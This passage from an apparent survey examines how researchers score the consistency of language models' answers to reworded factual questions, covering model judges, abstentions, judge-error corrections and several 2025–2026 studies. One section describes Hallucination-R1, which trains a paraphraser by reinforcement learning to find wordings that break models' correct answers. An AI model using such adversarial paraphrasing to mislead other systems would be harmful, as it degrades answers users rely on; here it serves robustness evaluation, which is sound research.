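Most recent studies use a language model as the judge. The judge can compare two answers directly, as in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, which asks a model whether both "give the same answer to the question". More often, the judge compares one answer with a reference and decides whether it is correct. Only direct comparison can show whether two wrong answers agree, but nearly all the evidence on judges' reliability comes from comparisons with a reference.

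After their pilot, Feng and colleagues scored 998 answers from five older systems to trivia questions and search queries. People looked up the facts for 400 of these answers, and 384 received a verdict of correct or incorrect. The table shows how much credit each method withheld from correct answers and gave to wrong ones.

| Method | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
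|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Answer contains the reference | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM, a model trained to detect equivalence | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Model judge, yes or no | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The model judge did far better than exact match, but it still marked about a fifth of the correct answers wrong. Much of this error came from the reference answers. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled wrong in the dataset were factually correct. Their own method, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against a note compiled from Wikipedia. The note helped with answers that would have been marked wrong using the references alone, but the plain yes-or-no judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset already labeled correct.

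The direction of a judge's errors varies with the task. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, sometimes because a correct answer was underspecified. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), by contrast, a judge of answers to Brazilian university entrance exams mostly erred by giving credit that people withheld. It agreed with the two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of verdicts, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%.

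A stronger and more recent judge still disagreed with people on some answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol's grades with those of three graduate students on responses from four frontier models, and the judge agreed with the students on 90.1–93.4% of responses. Most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages, so the share of responses that counted as complete recall differed by only 1.44 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the four models was identical. The judge is therefore accurate enough to rank models, but in a consistency test its errors don't cancel out in the same way, because each wrong grade can create a flip or hide one.

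Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Feng and colleagues ran four judges twice on the same answers. Verdicts of correct or incorrect were fairly stable, while "cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "coarser" or "partial" were among the least repeatable. A study that uses a separate category for compatible answers will therefore have some of its least repeatable verdicts in that category.

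### Hard cases

Several kinds of answer have no obviously right treatment, so a study has to choose a rule.

When one answer is broader than another, whether they should count as the same can depend on how the question is worded. "Scotland" is a true answer to where Redpath died but an incomplete answer to which city she died in, though the two questions look like paraphrases. Dates raise the same problem. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, and proposes grading against references at several levels of detail. In Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), mutual entailment put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups when the question was when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. The method therefore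 treated the model as uncertain, although the two answers are compatible. The researchers thought the difference probably didn't matter in that context.

**An approximate number.** SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, comes with a widely copied prompt for model judges. The version in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) accepts 115k, 120k and 124k as answers to one question but rejects 113k. A model that answers 115k and then 113k is therefore marked right and then wrong, even though those answers are much closer together than 115k and 124k, which are both marked right. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced the general rule with an explicit range for each numerical question. This makes the grading clearer, but two close answers can still fall on opposite sides of a range's limit.

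Two answers can state the same fact but use different names for the same person. For example, Obama's daughter Natasha is known as Sasha. *SealQA* (2025) uses a SimpleQA-style prompt that accepts an answer if it gives the formal name and explains the familiar one. Without that explanation, a judge has to know that both names belong to the same person, which is harder when the person is less famous. Exact match can only handle these cases with a list of every alias.

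The same prompt accepts a hedged answer that names both daughters and then adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check, but its rules on numbers count "around 100k" as not attempted. When Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA judge grade each response ten times, hedged answers were among those it graded least consistently, along with approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, and replies that the information was hard to find. They ran the judge at a temperature of 2, which exaggerates disagreement, so their test shows which cases are difficult but not how common such disagreements are in normal use.

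A model's consistency score depends on how the study treats abstentions. Suppose a model answers "Edinburgh" to three wordings of a question and "I don't know" to two. If two abstentions count as agreeing, four of the ten pairs match and consistency is 40%. If abstentions never agree with anything, it is 30%. If the study leaves them out, it is 100%. Each rule is defensible for some purpose, but under the first, a model that declines every question gets a perfect score. Reporting the abstention rate next to consistency makes such a score easy to spot.

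Two short biographies may agree that Redpath died in Edinburgh but disagree about the year. If the question was where she died, the answers match, even though neither full text entails the other. In a 2023 study, Raj and colleagues had a model shorten each answer to a few words before comparing it with others. Farquhar and colleagues, working with biographies of 21 people, split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions. Both approaches add a step at which a model can make mistakes.

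### Inconsistency that comes from the scoring

Some reported inconsistency may arise only because scoring counts two wordings of the same fact as different answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring accounts for much of the apparent sensitivity of language models to prompts. They tested seven models (four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three from OpenAI and Google) on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice, and three asked for free-form answers about stories, mathematics and short facts. The researchers measured how much accuracy varied between templates, both with rigid scoring and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge.

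Rigid scoring and the judge differed most for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In rigid scoring, the option to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer, regardless of what it wrote. Accuracy then ranged across templates from 0.25, about chance level with four options, to 0.90. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. The templates specified different reply formats, and a model about to write a full sentence probably assigns a low probability to a bare letter.

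The model rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. In mathematics, rigid scoring was already as stable as the judge's, because the program could match equivalent expressions. Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

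Hua and colleagues also had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 88% of the SimpleQA questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. With only 50 questions, the true share for SimpleQA could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Because people graded these answers, rigid scoring can't explain why answers to almost half of the GPQA questions received different grades under different templates.

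The study provides strong evidence against rigid scoring but less evidence about paraphrased questions. Its SimpleQA templates added an instruction before each question, such as an invitation to "channel your inner detective", without rewording the question itself. Most of its results are also averages, so a model could answer a different half of the questions correctly under each template without its accuracy changing. Even the 88% figure measures agreement between grades rather than answers, so a model that named 12 different wrong cities would count as perfectly consistent.

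### How judge errors change a consistency score

Even a good judge can distort the result when most answers really do agree. Let $\theta$ be the true share of pairs that agree, $s$ the share of equivalent pairs that the judge wrongly splits, and $m$ the share of different pairs that it wrongly merges. The expected measured agreement is

$$\theta(1 - s) + (1 - \theta)m.$$

Suppose that 95% of answer pairs state the same fact, and that the judge wrongly labels 5% of those pairs as different and 10% of the remaining pairs as the same. Measured agreement is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 90.75%, so measured inconsistency is 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%. The judge overstates inconsistency even though its error rate is twice as high on pairs that differ, because pairs that agree are 19 times as common.

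With the same judge, a model whose answers agree on 99% of pairs would have a measured agreement of 94.15%. The first model is five times as inconsistent as this one but appears only 1.6 times as inconsistent. Measured agreement is too low when true agreement is above $\theta = m/(s+m)$, here two-thirds, and too high when it is below. For example, a model with 50% true agreement would have a measured agreement of 52.5%.

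Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same formula for accuracy scores and reverse it to correct them. Applied to pairs of answers, the correction is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured agreement} - m}{1 - s - m} = \frac{0.9075 - 0.10}{0.85} = 0.95.$$

To use it, a study needs estimates of $s$ and $m$ from human-labelled pairs. A random sample of 200 pairs from the first model would contain only about 10 that truly differ, which is too few to estimate $m$ well. The study would have to deliberately seek out and label more disagreements.

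Judging errors build up faster in the all-correct and any-correct rates. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and its errors are independent, a model that answers ten wordings of a question correctly will have all ten answers pass only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If the judge also wrongly passes 3% of wrong answers, a fact that the model gets wrong under all ten wordings has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% chance of counting towards the any-correct rate. In practice, a judge tends to treat similar answers alike, so its errors won't be fully independent and both effects should be smaller.

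## Free-form questions put to chat models

Much of the evidence on chat models records whether each answer was correct, but not whether two wrong answers agreed. The detailed results that Faghih and colleagues published for 13 models in July 2026 are one example.

### Rewording the questions

Faghih and colleagues drew 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA and 511 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question several times. Some instructions suggested a change of structure, such as reordering clauses or swapping in safe synonyms, and others specified a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original or failed their two checks for equivalent meaning. Human reviewers agreed with those checks on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs they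 saw and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

The 13 models answered with deterministic decoding, which was meant to rule out sampling as a cause of different answers. Four judges graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three judges agreed, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5. This rule is probably why the number of SimpleQA questions scored ranges from 813 to 1,124 across models.

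### Steady averages and changing grades

The table gives SimpleQA results for eight of the models, as percentages. "Majority" is accuracy when each question receives the most common grade among its paraphrases. "Mixed grades" is the share of paraphrase sets with at least two different grades.

| Model | Original wording | Majority | All-correct | Any-correct | Mixed grades | Abstained on original |
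|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 95.9 |
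| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 97.1 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the original wording and the majority grade across paraphrases, but 29.7% of its paraphrase sets received more than one grade. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 got right in their original wording, 11.3% had a majority grade that wasn't correct, which lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. Of the questions that it didn't get right in their original wording, 7.2% had a correct majority grade, which raised its accuracy by 4.4 points.

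Gains this large are hard to explain if GPT-4.1 had simply memorised the benchmark's exact wording, because it would then mostly lose correct answers when the questions were reworded. GPT-4o's results were more lopsided, with a loss of 6.3 points and a gain of 2.9. But it also abstained more often on the paraphrases, so some of the lost answers may be abstentions rather than different answers.

The mixed-grade rate is a demanding measure because a single differing grade makes a set count as mixed. Faghih and colleagues also calculated how often two randomly drawn paraphrases of a question would receive different grades. The figure was 14% for GPT-4.1, 9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 19% for GPT-3.5. These are slight underestimates because the formula allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice.

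The pattern was the same on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was higher. GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on the original wordings and 75.1% by majority grade, while 21.0% of its sets had mixed grades. It answered 58.5% of questions correctly under every paraphrase and 85.7% under at least one. The small Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% by both methods, although the majority grade differed from the original grade on 23.1% of questions.

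Some of the mixed grades may come from faulty paraphrases. If 3.1% of SimpleQA paraphrases changed the question, and each set had eight paraphrases, about 22% of sets would contain at least one faulty one (1 − 0.969⁸). Fewer sets would get mixed grades for this reason, because many such faults wouldn't change the answer.

Faghih and colleagues tested a stricter filter on grade-school mathematics problems, keeping a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also accepted it. The share of problems whose majority grade differed from the original grade fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Loose paraphrases could therefore explain a fair part of the best models' small inconsistency on that dataset, but little of the weaker Llama-3 8B's larger inconsistency.

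The mixed-grade rates are also less certain than the accuracies. The paper's main results put them at 29.7% for GPT-4.1 and 18.0% for GPT-4.1-mini, but its breakdown by whether the original answer was correct implies overall rates of about 39% and 26%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What the grades hide

Faghih and colleagues compared grades rather than answers, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. This matters most for a model such as GPT-4.1-mini, which answered 79.9% of the original SimpleQA questions incorrectly and abstained on only 4.4%. Its mixed-grade rate of 18.0% is low for a model that usually attempts an answer, but the rate would be the same whether its wrong answers were identical or all different.

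Checking only whether a paraphrase changes an answer's correctness misses cases where a model gives two different wrong answers. For mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. On a set of harder problems, two random paraphrases led GPT-3.5 to give one correct and one incorrect answer 13% of the time, but two different numbers 35% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which was rarely wrong, the figures were 3% and 5%. Faghih and colleagues did not compare wrong factual answers with each other, so the corresponding gap on SimpleQA is unknown.

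Grades can also exaggerate inconsistency. If a model gives a wrong name under one wording and "I don't know" under another, its grade changes, but it hasn't made two conflicting claims. The majority grade differed from the original grade on 13.9% of GPT-4.1's questions. Changes to or from a correct answer account for 8.8 points, so the remaining 5.1 must be changes between a wrong answer and an abstention. Such changes make up about 16.6 of 21.8 points for GPT-3.5 and about 13 of 15 for Qwen-3 32B. Much of what looks like unstable knowledge in these two models is therefore inconsistency in whether they answer.

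Models that nearly always abstain look stable simply because they decline most paraphrases too. Qwen-2.5 7B declined 97.1% of the original questions, and only 5.0% of its sets had mixed grades, the second-lowest rate in the table. It answered only five questions correctly in their original wording, and the sets for four of those five had mixed grades.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

To study size, Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen-3 models, each with and without a mode that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Averaged over their four datasets, two of which are mathematical, models were more accurate and their grades changed less when they were larger or used the reasoning mode. The results are less uniform for the factual datasets taken separately. The table gives the percentage of questions whose majority grade differed from the grade on the original wording.

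| Parameters | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 10.9 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 20.2 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 9.5 |

Without reasoning, grades on SimpleQA became steadier as model size increased from 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest model is an exception only because it abstained on 90.3% of questions. Reasoning made grades steadier on TruthfulQA at every size, but on SimpleQA it made them less steady for the three largest models.

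One plausible reason is that reasoning can help a model identify a misconception but can't supply an obscure name or date that the model never stored. The three largest models were slightly less accurate on SimpleQA with reasoning than without. They also abstained more often, and the 14-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 24.8% to 60.0%. The extra changes of grade may therefore largely reflect switching between answering and abstaining. The comparison isn't exact, because fewer questions received an agreed grade when the models reasoned.

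Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, found a less regular effect of size. They gave 11 open models reworded questions from SimpleQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and measured the average similarity of the answers' embeddings. In English, four Qwen3 models scored 49.1 with 4 billion parameters, 48.4 with 14 billion, 57.2 with 80 billion and 55.0 with 235 billion. The largest model was the most accurate of the four (47.0%, against 39.3% for the next largest) but not the most consistent. Embedding similarity also depends on the length and style of answers, so a two-point difference between models could come from how they phrase their answers.

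### Opposite conclusions from similar figures

Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are more robust to prompt wording than researchers had believed, whereas Faghih and colleagues warned of an "illusion of stability". Yet both papers tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA with deterministic decoding, and their figures for individual questions are close.

People graded the answers that Hua and colleagues collected under 12 sets of instructions, and for 12% of the questions some answers were correct and others weren't. The nearest headline figure from Faghih and colleagues is the 18.0% of paraphrase sets with mixed grades, but that includes moves between wrong answers and abstentions. Counting only whether an answer was correct, the share of mixed sets is the any-correct rate minus the all-correct rate:

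$$22.5\% - 8.4\% = 14.1\%.$$

The 12% is imprecise because it is only six of 50 questions. The studies also varied different things, since Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the question. The similar figures therefore don't establish that instructions matter as much as the question's wording, but they remove the apparent contradiction about how often this model's grades change.

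The papers reached different conclusions because Hua and colleagues emphasised average accuracy, which can stay steady while many individual grades change. Suppose 14.1% of the 1,039 questions scored for GPT-4.1-mini could go either way, each with even odds and independently of the others. The standard deviation of accuracy between wordings would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.141 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1039}} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

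The instability would barely show in a benchmark comparison, but a user who asked one of the unstable questions would have an even chance of getting a wrong answer. This calculation assumes that no style of wording is harder overall. If one were, the average score would also change.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar contrast between averages and single questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran the same science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of solved examples. Estimates of how hard each question was for a model had a reliability of at most 0.65 (1 is perfect) when they came from a single combination. Averaging over all 32 gave a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Average scores can still change with wording, however. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that rewording multiple-choice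 questions lowered scores significantly but left the ranking of 34 models largely intact.

### Paraphrases chosen to break correct answers

Testers can also search for the wordings most likely to cause errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They began with about 7,000 questions that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered correctly. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the model to reword these questions. In this method, a model tries several outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

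The training had two stages. In the first, a paraphrase received a reward if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, classified it as keeping the original meaning, and a further reward if it differed from the other paraphrases in its group. In the second, a paraphrase received a reward only if it also made the answer wrong or imprecise, and the reward was larger for a clearly wrong answer than for one that was broader or narrower than the reference. Paraphrases classified as unfaithful received no reward in either stage.

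Yu and colleagues then tested the paraphrases on other models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording. The table gives the percentage of those questions that each model got wrong when given a single paraphrase, and the percentage it got wrong in at least one of five paraphrases.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one | SimpleQuestions, worst of five | TruthfulQA, one | TruthfulQA, worst of five |
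|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8 | 71.1 | 55.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6 | 71.2 | 48.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 41.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

SimpleQuestions is a set of short questions about facts in a database, and the training questions came from a separate part of it. On SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 lost about 10% of its correct answers under one paraphrase and about a quarter under the worst of five. Paraphrases from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters produced nearly the same rates for GPT-5 (9.8% and 25.3%). The other models lost between a third and two-fifths of their correct answers under one paraphrase. Each row covers a different group of questions because it includes only those the model first answered correctly (5,437 for GPT-5 and 2,106 for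 Qwen2.5-3B).

On PopQA, GPT-5's rates were 8.3% and 17.6%, but Yu and colleagues graded the answers on that dataset by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as a failure.

These figures come from deliberately confusing paraphrases, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary rewording leads to a wrong answer. The paraphrasing model was instructed to use "confusing stylistic patterns", and the suggestions included double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few people use when asking a simple factual question. Training then reinforced whatever caused errors. The instructions alone may account for much of the effect. When an untrained DeepSeek-V3 followed them, a single paraphrase turned 50.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on TruthfulQA into wrong ones, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser. All the rival paraphrasers received the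 same instructions, so the study has no comparable figure for ordinary rewordings.

The worst-of-five rate also rises with the number of attempts. If each paraphrase independently had a 9.9% chance of making GPT-5 fail, at least one of five would do so on 1 − 0.901⁵ ≈ 41% of questions. The observed rate is lower, at 26.0%, which suggests that failures cluster on a minority of fragile questions. Even so, testing 50 paraphrases would find more failures from the same model than testing five.

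Including only questions that the model first answered correctly also raises the rates. Some of those answers were right only because the original wording happened to suit the model, and it may answer wrongly when the wording changes. The calculation excludes cases where a paraphrase turns a wrong answer into a right one. For GPT-4.1 in the other study, these were as common as changes from right to wrong.

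Errors by the judge also matter more here. People accepted 83% of single paraphrases as equivalent on a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across the whole dataset. The difference is within the sampling error, but training rewarded any paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3 accepted and that led to a wrong answer. Unfaithful paraphrases that the judge missed would therefore be more common among the failures than in the sample as a whole.

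Some failures may not be false statements. In one example, the correct answer was "Spanish" and the model replied "unknown" to the paraphrase. In another, the correct answer was "Greek", and two paraphrases produced "English" and "film". The reply "film" looks more like a misreading of the question than a conflicting memory of the fact.

The experiment shows that damaging paraphrases are easy to find, and that those found with one small model also work on much larger ones. The damaging paraphrases were about as long and as grammatically complex as harmless ones, so length and complexity alone don't explain the failures.

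### The same-wording control

When a model samples its answers, some of the disagreement between its answers to two wordings of a question would occur even if the wording stayed the same. A same-wording control measures that part by repeating the identical question.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives answer $k$ to one wording, and $q_k$ the probability that it gives the same answer to another. Two sampled answers, one for each wording, disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and two answers to the second with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of these two same-wording rates from the rate across wordings leaves

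$$\text{effect of wording} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The disagreement rate between two wordings, minus the average rate within each wording, is zero when both wordings produce the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a model answers Edinburgh with a probability of 80% and London with 20% under one wording of the Redpath question, and 60% and 40% under the other. Answers to different wordings disagree 44% of the time. Answers to the same wording disagree 32% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, an average of 40%. Only 4 of the 44 percentage points therefore come from the change of wording, but a study without the same-wording control would attribute all 44 to it.

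Faghih et al., Yu et al. and Hua et al. all used deterministic decoding instead of repeating the question. This is a reasonable precaution, but only a partial substitute.

Server load can alter a response even at temperature zero, as Horace He's experiment with a prompt about Richard Feynman showed. Most of that variation wouldn't change a short factual answer, but it could when two answers are nearly tied in probability. Those answers are also the most likely to change when the question is reworded, so researchers could mistake this variation for an effect of paraphrasing.

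Deterministic decoding also measures something different from what most users experience. In the example above, Edinburgh is the likelier answer under both wordings, so the deterministic answers agree and don't show the shift from 80% to 60%. If the two answers instead had probabilities of 51% and 49% under one wording and the reverse under the other, the deterministic answers would always disagree, even though the wording had almost no effect on sampled answers. A study could report both kinds of result by recording one deterministic answer and several sampled answers to each wording.

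### A test of models from 2026

The newest chat model in Yu and colleagues' table is GPT-5, released in 2025, and newer models could behave differently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, and repeated identical prompts. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

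The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. On average, they solved 85.8% of families consistently over repeated tries and variants, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

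Part of the fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time on each try would get four independent tries all correct only 89% of the time. The selection of questions also widens the gap, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries.

The exam mostly tests skills such as counting, basic arithmetic and following instructions, rather than factual recall. One question requires counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The variants aren't strict paraphrases, because changing the objects or layout can change the answer. The 85.8% therefore combines the effects of random variation, new wording and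 new content, and can't be compared with the all-correct rates for SimpleQA. It does show that the best models of late 2026 could still fail an easy task after solving it, or a close variant, on another attempt.

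## How accuracy and consistency come apart

Two models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how much their answers depend on wording. Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly under a randomly chosen wording. Some questions have a high $p$ and others a low one, and accuracy is the mean of $p$ over all the questions. If a test uses $k$ wordings and treats them as independent draws, the three rates are

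$$\text{accuracy} = E[p], \qquad \text{all-correct} = E[p^k], \qquad \text{any-correct} = E[1-(1-p)^k],$$

where $E$ is the average over questions.

Take two models that are both 60% accurate. Model A always answers 60% of the questions correctly and never gets the others right, so its $p$ is always 1 or 0. Model B has a $p$ of 0.6 on every question. With five wordings, the results are:

| | Accuracy | All-correct | Any-correct | Fails on the next wording after a correct answer |
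|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 7.8% | 99.0% | 40% |

A test with one wording per question can't tell these models apart.

Real models fall between Model A and Model B. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4% across the SimpleQA wordings that Faghih and colleagues tried. If it resembled Model B, with the same $p$ on every question, eight wordings would give an all-correct rate of 0.04% and an any-correct rate of 97.6%. The actual figures were 25.0% and 49.2%, much closer to Model A. GPT-4.1 was right under every wording or under none for about 76% of the questions. Wording strongly affected its answers to the other 24%, on which its accuracy averaged about 51%.

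### Why a correct first answer can mislead

Some studies keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly, then reword them and count the failures. The expected failure rate on a new wording is

$$1 - \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]},$$

which is 40% for Model B, even if the new wording is no harder than the old one. The selection causes the apparent fall in accuracy, from 100% to 60%, because it keeps the questions on which the model happened to succeed.

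The questions left out show the opposite effect. Model B answers 24% of all questions correctly under the first wording and wrongly under the second (0.6 × 0.4), and another 24% the other way round. If the wordings are equally hard, the two groups have the same expected size, $E[p(1-p)]$. Correct answers lost under the new wordings are therefore evidence that those wordings are harder only if they outnumber the correct answers gained. The failure rates that Yu and colleagues reported for damaging paraphrases include this selection effect.

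### Does one correct answer reveal hidden knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues argue that the any-correct rate reflects stored knowledge, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when a model writes its answer freely. A model asked for the capital of France, for example, could name any of thousands of cities, so one that names Paris even once has probably stored the fact.

The argument is sound for a single guess among thousands of cities, but a model often has far fewer plausible answers to choose from, and each new wording gives it another chance. If a model guesses independently among $m$ equally plausible answers, it will be right at least once in $k$ wordings with probability $1-(1-1/m)^k$. For eight wordings:

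| Plausible answers | Chance of at least one correct guess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 83.2% |
| 20 | 33.7% |
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% |

A question about a person's religion or occupation may have only a handful of plausible answers, and a person's name can narrow the choice of birthplace to one country. Even with deterministic decoding, a model with no stored answer can make a different guess for each wording.

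Even on SimpleQA, where guessing is hard, luck could explain many of the cases in which a model fails on a question's original wording but answers a paraphrase correctly. GPT-4.1-mini answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 8.8% of the questions that it did not answer correctly in their original wording. With eight paraphrases per question, a 1.1% chance of success on each would be enough to produce that rate. GPT-4.1's rate was 20.4%, which would require a 2.8% chance on each paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, where the choice is often between a misconception and its denial, GPT-4.1's rate was 44.8%, and even Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, had a rate of 30.4%.

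Correct answers to most paraphrases of a question are better evidence of knowledge than a single correct answer. GPT-4.1 answered most paraphrases correctly for 7.2% of the SimpleQA questions that it missed in their original wording. Independent guesses with a 2.8% chance of success would almost never produce a correct majority, so such luck is a poor explanation for roughly a third of the 20.4% of missed questions that had at least one correct answer. A correct majority still doesn't prove knowledge, because a model that always gives the most common answer for a type of question will sometimes be right under every wording.

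Researchers could directly measure the effect of guessing by choosing a plausible wrong answer for each question in advance, such as another city in the same country. If a model gives that wrong answer to at least one wording of a question nearly as often as it gives the correct one, the any-correct rate mostly reflects guessing.

### Accuracy limits disagreement

For a question with one correct answer, two wordings can produce different answers only if at least one of those answers is wrong. If the error rates under the two wordings are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

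$$P(\text{disagree}) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

If a model's error rates on two phrasings of the same questions are 3% and 4%, it can contradict itself on at most 7% of them. If both rates are 40%, the limit is 80%, and once the rates add up to 100% there is no limit. A highly accurate model must therefore be consistent, but an inaccurate one may agree with itself on every question, on none, or anywhere in between. This limit doesn't hold if a study accepts both "Edinburgh" and "Scotland" as correct but counts them as different answers.

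Pairwise consistency also depends on whether a model's wrong answers match. Model A's consistency is at least 60%, and reaches 100% if it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question. For Model B, both answers are right on 36% of pairs and both are wrong on 16%, so its consistency is between 36% and 52%.

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, found that models with low accuracy could differ in how consistently they answered paraphrased questions. They wrote between 3 and 10 paraphrase templates for each of the 16 question types in PopQA, which expanded its 14,267 questions to 118,643 in a dataset they called PopQA-TP. Writing the templates by hand avoided errors that automatic paraphrasing can introduce, such as changing "composer" to "vocalist".

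One study tested five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and measured consistency as the average similarity of the answers' embeddings. The two most accurate models, MPT-Instruct2 and GPT-NeoX, got only 22.4% and 18.4% of the answers right, and they were less consistent than the other three. Question types with higher accuracy generally had higher consistency, but religion had high consistency and relatively low accuracy. There are few common religions, so a model can easily give the same wrong answer each time.

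### Predicting errors without an answer key

If a question has only one correct answer and two answers to it disagree, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Answers that agree can also be wrong, but agreement may still make a correct answer more likely. Rabinovich and colleagues tested how well agreement predicts whether a model will answer the original question correctly.

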